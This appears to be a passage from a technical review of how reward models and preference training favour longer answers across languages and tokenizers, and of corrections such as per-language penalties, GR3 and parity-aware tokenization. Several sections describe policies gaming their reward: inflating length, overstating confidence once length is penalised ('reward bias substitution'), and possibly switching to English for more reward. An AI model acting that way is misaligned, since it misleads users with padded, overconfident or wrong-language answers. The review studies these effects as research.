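Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to an English answer's score for 100 extra tokens that do not improve it. A penalty of 0.002 per token cancels this bias. In a language with a token premium of 3, the same extra text takes 300 tokens, so the penalty subtracts 0.6. This is still the right correction if the bias depends on the number of tokens, because the bias is then also 0.6. But if it depends on the amount of content, the bias is still 0.2 and the penalty subtracts 0.4 too much. A longer answer that should win by 0.3 would then lose by 0.1.

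Dividing the token count by the premium fixes this case but fails if the bias does depend on token count. The table shows the length effect that remains on the longer answer after each correction.

| What the bias follows | Bias before correction | 0.002 per token | 0.002 per token, count divided by 3 | Penalty fitted in this language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | +0.6 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Half tokens, half content | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
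| Content | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty fitted separately in each language works in all three cases, as long as the fit measures only the bias, so the developer doesn't need to know what the reward model responds to. If the bias follows content, the fitted α is a third of the English one. The unit hardly matters either, because a developer who counts characters gets a different α but subtracts about the same amount.

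A per-character penalty carried over from English would not depend on the tokenizer, but it would still depend on the writing system. Chinese needs far fewer characters than English for the same content, so if the bias grows with the amount of content, the penalty would remove too little of it in Chinese.

The right length penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of eight reward models and used the results to rank chatbots. The penalty usually brought the rankings closer to established ones, but it made one reward model's ranking worse and had no effect on another's. They attribute these different effects to differences in the scale of the models' scores. The scale can also differ between languages within one reward model. Zhou and colleagues found that scores varied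 most in English, so a penalty that suits English scores could be too strong for other languages.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with a curve estimated from the scores. They assume that a score is the sum of a quality term and a bias that depends only on length, and that longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. The average score at each length then gives the bias, up to a constant. If responses of about 1,000 characters average 0.5 and those of about 2,000 characters average 0.9, the correction lowers the longer responses' scores by 0.4 relative to the shorter ones'.

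The method estimates the average score at a given length by fitting a straight line through the scores of the responses closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. It requires no preference labels or retraining.

The researchers tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench, an English benchmark. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when they subtracted the fixed penalty before fitting the curve. Changes for individual models ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. However, the shorter response is the correct one in 60 per cent of RewardBench's pairs, so the benchmark favours any correction that lowers the scores of long responses. Multiplying the fitted correction by 1.4, which goes beyond removing the correlation with length, raised the average gain slightly, to 3.14 points.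 On a benchmark where the better responses are usually longer, the same correction could lower accuracy.

The correction also changed the policies trained on the scores. The researchers took five responses per prompt that Meng and colleagues had sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With the original scores, the average answer grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.8 per cent. With the fitted curve, the average answer shrank to 1,867 characters and the win rate was 51.4 per cent. The fixed penalty achieved 50.0 per cent, so most of this gain did not require a curve.

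All these tests used English benchmarks and fitted one curve to the whole set of responses. In a multilingual set, a single curve could mistake a difference between languages for a length effect. Suppose English responses average 200 tokens and a score of 0, while responses in another language average 500 tokens and a score of 1. Within each language, length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens and no effect on the score. A straight line fitted to equal numbers of responses from each language has a slope of 0.0023 per token. Subtracting that line from the scores would wrongly take 0.23 from an answer for every 100 extra tokens, in both languages.

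This is a realistic risk, since Zhou and colleagues found large differences between languages in average scores for the same content. Fitting a separate curve for each language avoids it and requires little data or computation. Huang and colleagues report that a few hundred scored responses are enough for an improvement, and that fitting a curve to 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

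Pooling different prompts causes a similar problem even in English. Lamparth and colleagues applied the calibration to five reward models and used each to pick the best of several responses. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On grade-school mathematics, all five models favoured longer responses after the correction, and the correlation was stronger than before for the four newer ones. Preference training compares responses to the same prompt, so a developer needs to check the correlation within prompts as well as within languages.

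### Removing length from the reward model

Other methods change the reward model instead of its scores. ODIN, from 2024, gives one network two output layers. Training makes the first layer's scores correlate with length and keeps the second layer's scores as uncorrelated with length as possible. The policy then learns only from the second layer's scores, which should reflect quality but not length.

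Zhao and colleagues, whose fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, argue that a linear correlation misses this shape. Their method has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. They train a small network to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone.
3. They continue training the reward model on preference pairs, with an extra loss equal to the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions.

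The last stage alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the fitted curve follows the bias as it changes. The table gives the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter reward models on held-out preference pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| Bias fitting | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

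Bias fitting reduced the gap between the two kinds of pairs from 21 points to 4. The small loss in overall accuracy was to be expected, because the preferred response was longer in 58 per cent of the pairs, so favouring length helped. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses, their choices averaged 170 tokens with the ordinary model, 146 with bias fitting and 123 with ODIN. Bias fitting had the highest length-adjusted win rate, at 72.8 per cent, compared with 71.6 for ODIN and 70.3 for the ordinary model.

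Zhao and colleagues count length in tokens, fit one curve and report no results by language. Within one language, the unit would matter little for a linear correlation, since tripling every length leaves the correlation unchanged. The small network needs to be given the language, because 300 tokens of Khmer contain much less text than 300 tokens of English. With a mixture of languages, both methods could also attribute differences in average scores between languages to length, as a single calibration curve would.

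These reward models, however, need no penalty after training, so there is no number such as 0.002 to carry over into another language. If a network learns from English pairs to ignore length, it may also do so in other languages, whichever unit of length the bias followed. The multilingual reward model from HelpSteer3 is a hint that this could work, since it responded only weakly to length in English and was not trained on English preferences. A direct test would measure the length slope in several languages before and after an English-only correction.

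In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) instead change the training data. They generate pairs of responses with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content, so that the reward model can learn to distinguish content from length. They report less length bias in the scores and more concise answers from the policy.

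Such pairs should still work after translation. If both responses have the same premium, the ratio of their token counts stays the same. A developer could therefore translate the pairs without choosing a unit or a penalty, although translation errors could introduce a new difference in quality between the responses.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, correct for length during GRPO. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, compares each response with the average length of the group sampled for the same prompt:

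corrected reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

GR3 multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a length penalty, because a subtracted penalty lets a policy gain reward by writing very short answers, even bad ones. In the GR3 experiments with subtraction, answers shrank quickly and the task reward fell at every penalty strength tested. With multiplication, a bad answer has little reward to rescale, so it gains little from being short.

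They chose α by running a short trial and taking the largest value at which a response with the group's highest reward and average length almost never got a negative advantage. This value was 0.33. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, trained with a reward model and without its reasoning mode.

| | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
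| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Answers on Arena-Hard doubled in length with ordinary GRPO but grew by only seven tokens with GR3, which also scored higher, so the improvement did not require the extra length. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GR3 matched GRPO's Arena-Hard score using 1,377 tokens instead of 2,374.

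GR3 divides each response's token count by the group average, so a token premium cancels if all responses in the group are in one language. Two English answers of 200 and 300 tokens average 250, which gives factors of 0.79 and 0.72. At a premium of 3, the answers have 600 and 900 tokens and average 750, so the factors are the same. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, GR3 therefore does not become stricter in languages that need more tokens.

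The correction also does not become stricter when it should. With the earlier bonus of 0.002 per token, the shorter and better of two such answers leads by 0.2 in English but trails by 0.2 in translation. Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response from each answer's score, then use the logistic function to convert the result to a reward between 0 and 1. If the reference score is halfway between the two answers' scores, the rescaled rewards in English are 0.42 for the shorter answer and 0.34 for the longer one. In translation both are 0.38, so the better answer no longer leads.

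When a group mixes languages, however, the correction can favour the language that uses fewer tokens. For an English answer of 200 tokens and an equally good translation of 600, the factors are 0.86 and 0.67. The English answer then gets 28 per cent more reward for the same content, which could encourage the policy to switch to English. Measuring each response against others in its own language would remove this incentive, but a group of eight may contain only one or two responses in a given language. The main experiments do not separate languages, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

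### A separate penalty for each language

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fit a separate length penalty for each language in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, the only correction here that does so. They took a version of Llama 3 8B trained on English preferences with DPO and used its implicit reward to label responses in other languages.

The policy wrote ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts, translated into every training language. The researchers scored each response as an answer to the English prompt, preceded by an instruction to reply in the relevant language, and subtracted α × length from the score. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for another round of DPO, with an added loss that raises the probability of the preferred response. The researchers trained one policy on all the languages and repeated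 the procedure once.

The fitting rule chooses α separately for each language so that preferred and rejected responses are as close as possible in average length. If the preferred responses are longer on average, raising α changes which responses rank first and last until the difference disappears. A language's premium does not distort this rule, because if every response had three times as many tokens but the same scores, a third of the original α would select the same pairs. The rule also corrects for any length effect from summing log-ratios over tokens, which SimPO and length-normalized DPO would handle differently, by dividing by length.

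The table compares one round of training with and without the penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Language | Length-adjusted win rate, no penalty | Length-adjusted win rate, with penalty | Raw win rate, no penalty | Raw win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.8% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 26.4% |
| Spanish | 14.0% | 14.5% | 21.1% | 19.5% |
| Russian | 15.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
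| German | 12.8% | 14.5% | 21.5% | 19.7% |
| French | 12.7% | 17.1% | 20.8% | 21.2% |

The average response had 1,695 characters before this round, 2,474 after training without the penalty and 2,024 after training with it. The length-adjusted win rate rose in all five languages, while the raw win rate fell in all but French. Since the judge may favour long answers, the length-adjusted rate is the better guide, although the adjustment is an estimate.

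The improvement did not consistently increase with token counts. French gained the most, but English, whose premium is 1 by definition, came second. The comparison also cannot show that fitting α per language helped, because the alternative was no penalty. Testing this would require runs with a single α for all languages, preferably with languages such as Khmer, whose premiums are high enough for the choice to matter.

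The labels were noisy. Given 100 pairs per language, GPT-4o agreed with the implicit reward on 71 per cent of the English pairs and 61 to 69 per cent of those in the other languages. Some pairs that the penalty changed therefore probably had no clear winner.

In a separate run with English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai, two rounds of training raised the length-adjusted win rate from 3.0 to 7.9 per cent in Bengali, from 2.6 to 3.2 in Swahili and from 10.3 to 23.2 in Thai. No run in these languages omitted the penalty, so its contribution there is unknown.

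The results for English were different. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 17.2 to 22.0 per cent in the first round and fell back to 17.7 in the second, while its raw win rate kept rising, from 17.4 to 24.5 and then 32.1. The wide gap between the two rates suggests that the English answers had become long. Yang and colleagues suspect that length preferences learned from the other languages did not suit English. If so, penalizing length separately in each language does not stop the length preferences of one language from affecting another, because every pair updates the same policy. In the run with European languages, English reached a similar raw win rate, 31.4 per cent, but kept a length-adjusted rate of 21.2.

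### When longer answers are better

Making preferred and rejected responses equally long removes length bias, but it also removes a justified difference in length if length is related to quality.

In the earlier example, scores rose by 0.2 per 100 words although the reward model penalised length by 0.1. A fitted correction would subtract this 0.2 as if it were a preference for length. The penalty at equal quality would then triple, from 0.1 to 0.3 per 100 words, and a longer answer would get no credit for the information that made it better.

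Post-hoc calibration and the fitting rule of Yang and colleagues depend on this assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail for some kinds of prompts and suggest multiplying the correction by a constant, which a developer can lower to keep part of the length effect. Zhao and colleagues also question whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often prefer a thorough explanation.

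The relationship between length and quality may also differ between languages. If a policy knows little Swahili, its short answers may be the ones that fail to answer the question, so a fitted length penalty would remove a large, justified difference in scores. In another language, the policy's long answers may be full of repetition, as in the pilot experiment by Fan and colleagues. Suppose this repetition lowers quality by 0.3 per 100 words, while the reward model adds 0.1 per 100 words for length. Scores then fall by 0.2 per 100 words, so the correction would add 0.2 and cancel the remaining penalty for repetition.

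Fitting a separate correction for each language accounts for differences in tokenization, but it doesn't separate length bias from real differences in quality. To do that, a developer would need responses that differ in length but not in quality, such as the pairs of equally good translations that professional annotators selected for Zhang and colleagues. The change in score per unit of length within such pairs estimates the bias alone. Collecting a few hundred pairs in each language would cost far more than fitting a curve to existing scores.

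### Moving the bias to another feature

A length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still make a policy worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
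| Mean response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, a value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the policy's tendency to give in to users who disagree did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

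Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model may favour several features that have little to do with quality, and when a penalty stops one of them from raising the reward, the policy can learn to use another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. Expressing doubt adds words, so a policy penalised for length may stop doing it even if confidence has no effect on the reward model's scores. In both cases, a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

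The researchers also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always rule out such an outcome. In a simplified mathematical setting, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same and change only the reference model. The correction succeeds with one reference model and lowers the true reward with another, although every benchmark score is identical. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough about other features of the trained policy to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their responses, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

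In multilingual training, a length penalty can reward a policy for switching languages. If the reward model has no preference for longer answers to offset it, a penalty of 0.002 per token favours short answers. A policy then gains 0.8 by replacing a 600-token answer with its 200-token English equivalent, twice what it would gain by cutting the original to 400 tokens. No published experiment appears to have tested whether length penalties cause such switches, but training runs should record the share of answers in the user's language, which would reveal them.

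## Changing the tokenizer

A tokenizer that splits text more evenly across languages would change the token counts themselves, whereas length corrections change only the rewards. It would therefore also affect response caps and per-token averages, which a corrected reward model cannot fix.

### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Where ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the pair that is most frequent overall, the parity-aware version by Foroutan and colleagues chooses each merge in three steps:

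1. Split a small set of translated sentences with the merges learned so far, and find the language that needs the most tokens.
2. Count neighbouring pairs only in that language's training text, and choose the most frequent one.
3. Add the merged pair to the vocabulary and apply the merge to the text of every language.

Suppose the English training text contains "cat" ten times and "hat" five times, and the Swahili text contains "paka" (cat) twice and "kaka" (brother) once. The translated set contains only "cat" and "paka". At first every letter is a token, so "cat" takes three tokens and "paka" takes four, a premium of 1.33.

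The most frequent pair overall is a with t, which occurs 15 times. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges it, which leaves "cat" with two tokens and "paka" with four, so the premium rises to 2. The parity-aware version counts pairs only in the Swahili text, where the most frequent is k with a, which occurs four times. Merging that pair turns "paka" into p, a, ka, so both words take three tokens and the premium is 1. However, the parity-aware merge shortens the training text only from 57 tokens to 53, while the ordinary merge shortens it to 42.

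Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages need equally many tokens for the same content. With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007. With only two languages, these values would correspond to premiums of 1.29 and 1.03. Using 100 translated sentences was enough to reach 0.014.

The average test sentence, with every language weighted equally, took about 36 tokens with either method. Since the gaps between languages narrowed while this average stayed level, some languages must have needed more tokens than before. English was probably one of them, in which case part of the fall in premiums came from longer English sequences.

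The method achieved less when 60 languages shared the same number of vocabulary entries and the tokenizer was trained on a different collection of text. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.144 to 0.083, which for two languages would correspond to a fall in the premium from 1.81 to 1.40. The average sentence became about 5 per cent longer in tokens. Neither experiment included a language with a premium as high as Khmer's 8.50 with Llama 3's tokenizer.

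### Effects on model quality

The test in which evening out token counts barely changed accuracy was milder than these results suggest. Its language models used a hybrid method, which learns the first half of the merges in the ordinary way and the rest with the parity-aware rule. This lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.067 to about 0.03. Some scores were also too close to chance to reveal any harm. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 24.95 per cent, and random guessing would give 25.

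Later studies are less reassuring. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained models with 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and compared them in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error that does not depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. A parity-aware tokenizer had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.017, but its model scored 0.7255 bits per byte on held-out text, against 0.7116 for the best model. The difference is only 2 per cent, but about 13 times the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds. Meister suggests, but did not test, that the new vocabulary entries for small languages appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn much about them.

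Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, changed each language's share of the tokenizer's training text and kept the model's training text the same. Leaving a language out made predictions worse in all 31 languages. But giving 30 languages equal shares, which favours small languages, also made predictions worse on average for the 15 smallest in all five comparisons. When the smallest languages got the largest shares, Tamil received the most and its predictions worsened the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. This decline was about half as large, 0.14, when the model's training text contained no repetition.

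These experiments changed the tokenizer's training text, not the merge rule. The researchers do not claim that reallocation always does harm, but they recommend starting from proportional shares and testing any departure from them. A reward model built on a base model with reallocated shares could have a Tamil premium close to 1 and still judge Tamil answers less accurately than before.

### Vocabulary sizes and merges across spaces

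Arnett and colleagues (2025) found that giving all single-language tokenizers the same larger vocabulary size did not narrow the gaps between them, but choosing a separate size for each language did. They fitted a curve to each language's token counts at different vocabulary sizes, used it to estimate the size that would give a chosen token count, and trained a tokenizer of that size.

They also used SuperBPE, which fills the first 90 per cent of the vocabulary in the ordinary way and then allows merges across spaces, so a token can cover several words. This lowered the average token count at all six vocabulary sizes they tested.

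The study reports the spread of token counts between languages, not premiums. The table converts its statistical tests into changes in variance.

| Change to the tokenizers | Variance of token counts between languages |
|---|---|
| Larger vocabulary, same size for all | No significant change |
| Separate vocabulary size for each language | −85% |
| Merges across spaces, 65,536 entries | −54% |
| Merges across spaces, 131,072 entries | −29% (not significant) |
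| Merges across spaces, 262,144 entries | +34% (not significant) |

An 85 per cent fall in variance cuts the typical distance from the average by 61 per cent. A language that needed 50 per cent more tokens than average would then need about 19 per cent more. The true reduction may be smaller, because the test compares 81 tokenizers with 388 others, about four per language, and the comparison group may include other settings that widened its spread.

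The study's text reports lower variance with merges across spaces at every vocabulary size, but its table cannot support this because the ratio of the two variances falls from above 1 to below 1 as the vocabulary grows. The percentages above assume that the text is right about the smaller sizes. Some SuperBPE runs also failed, leaving 66 to 74 languages to compare with 97.

Adjusting each language's vocabulary size evens out token counts better when merges can cross spaces. Without such merges, no choice of vocabulary sizes gave Telugu, Khmer and German the same token count, because each word needs at least one token. Arnett and colleagues estimate that allowing merges across spaces could bring ten randomly chosen languages to almost exactly the same count.

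### A shared vocabulary for Indian languages

A multilingual model has one vocabulary, so its developer cannot directly set how much of it each language gets. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they built a tokenizer for English and 22 Indian languages. Combining separate tokenizers worked poorly. Telugu, for example, took 1.95 tokens per word with the combined tokenizer, compared with 1.40 with its own. They instead trained one tokenizer on text mixed in proportions that gave each script roughly its intended share of the vocabulary.

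The rule for dividing text before any merges greatly affected the number of tokens per word. Tamil averaged 6.53 tokens per word with GPT-2's rule and 2.07 with Llama 4's, while English stayed at about 1.3. Older rules can separate a letter from its vowel sign, and no merge can then rejoin them. But with Llama 4's rule, Urdu rose from 1.29 to 1.47 tokens per word, and Santali from 2.71 to 3.60.

The final recipe builds the first 180,000 entries from merges within words, then adds 20,000 that may cover phrases but not cross the end of a sentence. The table gives tokens per word for Llama 4's tokenizer, the new tokenizer without phrases, and the full recipe. The last row gives the change in token premium from Llama 4 to the full recipe, which follows from the identity linking fertility to the premium because the ratio of word counts cancels.

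| | English | Hindi | Urdu | Tamil | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.76 | 5.87 | 10.51 |
| Without phrases | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 2.07 | 1.65 |
| Full recipe | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 2.12 | 1.65 |
| Change in premium | – | −20% | −2% | −57% | −81% |

Urdu needs 18 per cent fewer tokens than with Llama 4, but its premium over English hardly changes because the reduction for English is almost as large. The phrase stage shortened English by 16 per cent but did not shorten Tamil, which raised Tamil's premium by about 22 per cent. Arnett and colleagues gave each language its own vocabulary in their experiments. In a shared vocabulary, merges across spaces probably favour phrases from the largest language in the training data, as ordinary merges do.

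Models with a billion parameters, trained on the same data with the same compute, performed about equally with the two tokenizers. They averaged 39.4 per cent on Indian-language benchmarks with the new tokenizer and 38.8 per cent with Llama 4's, and the English average was 27.9 per cent with both.

### Bytes and learned segments

Arnett and colleagues describe two other designs, both from 2024, that change the units below the vocabulary. MYTE shortens byte sequences by assigning unused byte codes to morphemes, the meaningful parts of words such as roots and endings. It needs a morpheme dictionary prepared in advance. MAGNET takes raw bytes, learns where to place boundaries using a separate predictor for each script, and pools the bytes between two boundaries into one unit. Both make sequence lengths more even across languages than plain bytes do.

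A more recent encoding uses the same number of units for every character. This removes the extra bytes that scripts such as Burmese take up, but a language that needs more characters to express the same content still has longer sequences.

With learned segments, a developer also has to choose the unit for measuring length. If the model reads pooled segments but still writes its answers byte by byte, a cap or an average in bytes would reintroduce the byte premium.

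### What equal token counts would change

Suppose a new tokenizer reduced a language's premium from 3 to 1 without making English sequences longer. A cap on response tokens would then allow the same content in both languages. SimPO's target margin would require the same lead in nats in both, and length-normalized DPO would no longer shrink the reward difference to a third for the language that had the higher premium.

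The two languages might still have different log-probabilities. At an information parity of 0.7, the other language's sum and average per token would both be 1.43 times the English ones, so averaging instead of summing would leave the same relative gap.

A reward model's bias for or against length would also remain. In the earlier example, where each token adds 0.002 points, equal token counts would cut the longer answer's gain from 0.6 to 0.2, the same as in English. The longer answer would still gain 0.2 points in every language without being better. If the bias depends on the amount of content, the new tokenizer would not change it.

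A tokenizer that equalizes token counts across languages also does so only on average, for a particular set of texts. Foroutan and colleagues chose merges using one part of a translated collection and measured the result on another part of it. Chatbot answers full of code, lists or English names could have different premiums.

### Adapting existing models

A model learns a separate set of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, so a developer cannot replace a finished model's tokenizer without further training. Rana and colleagues replaced the tokenizer of Llama-3.2-1B. Tokens in both vocabularies kept their embeddings, and each new token started with the average embedding of the tokens the old tokenizer would split it into. They then trained only the embeddings and the output layer, on 40 billion tokens. The model averaged 57 per cent on four Indian-language benchmarks,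 compared with 58 per cent with the original tokenizer. On MMLU, an English knowledge test, it scored 29 per cent instead of 32.

That model only predicted text. A reward model's score depends on its internal state at the last token, and new embeddings would change that state. A developer would have to check the scores against preference pairs again and probably repeat the reward training.

The policy and the reward model can use different tokenizers. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that 45 to 55 per cent of the vocabulary of the language model LLaDA has no match in the vocabularies of Qwen3 and Llama 3, which many reward models are built on. This causes no difficulty when a developer only wants to pick the best of several responses, because the system turns each response back into text and the reward model tokenizes it again. But it also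 means that changing one model's tokenizer does not change the other's token counts.

| | New tokenizer for the policy only | New tokenizer for the reward model only |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on response length | More equal | Unchanged |
| Per-token averages in SimPO, length-normalized DPO and GRPO | More equal | Unchanged |
| Reward model's response to its own token count | Unchanged | More equal |
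| Preference for long or short answers within a language | Remains | Remains |

If the policy's tokenizer changes, the reference model's must change with it, because the KL penalty compares their probabilities token by token. PPO's value model takes the policy's tokens as input, so it also needs the new vocabulary.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained reward models, or run preference training, with two different tokenizers and compared the results by language. Suitable base models already exist. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released 14 models in *TokSuite* with the same architecture, training data and starting point but different tokenizers, along with tests in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The models that Meister and colleagues released may be more suitable because they cover 31 languages, and some differ only in the languages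 used to train the tokenizer.

The smallest adequate design would use two of those models, one with a tokenizer trained only on English and one with a tokenizer trained on all 31 languages. A researcher would train three reward models from each, with different random seeds but the same English preference pairs. Training on English alone gives a token effect the best chance to appear, because translated pairs would let the reward models learn a smaller slope per token for other languages.

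The six reward models would then score pairs of equally good answers in English, German and Tamil, with one answer in each pair longer by the equivalent of 100 English tokens. Suppose Tamil's premium is 6 with the English tokenizer and 1.5 with the second, and both sets of reward models add 0.2 for the extra length in English. The longer Tamil answer should gain 1.2 with the first tokenizer and 0.3 with the second if the models respond to the number of tokens, but 0.2 with both if they respond to the amount of content. German, whose premium would change less, should fall in between. If the score differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 1, 400 pairs per language would give each average difference a standard error of 0.05.

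The tokenizer would also affect how well the models process Tamil, which could change the length slope on its own. Repeating the training with preference pairs in which the shorter answer is usually preferred would help separate this from any effect of token counts. An effect of token counts should change sign along with the bias, whereas poor processing of Tamil should make the slope weaker or noisier with either set of pairs.

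To test the effect on policies, a researcher would train a policy with each combination of policy tokenizer and reward-model tokenizer, for four training runs per seed. They would record answer length in words and the share of truncated answers in each language. Models with 1.27 billion parameters may be too weak for this test, since Meister and colleagues found that they scored close to chance on several benchmarks. A stronger open model with a new tokenizer could replace them, as long as a second copy keeps its original tokenizer and gets the same additional training.
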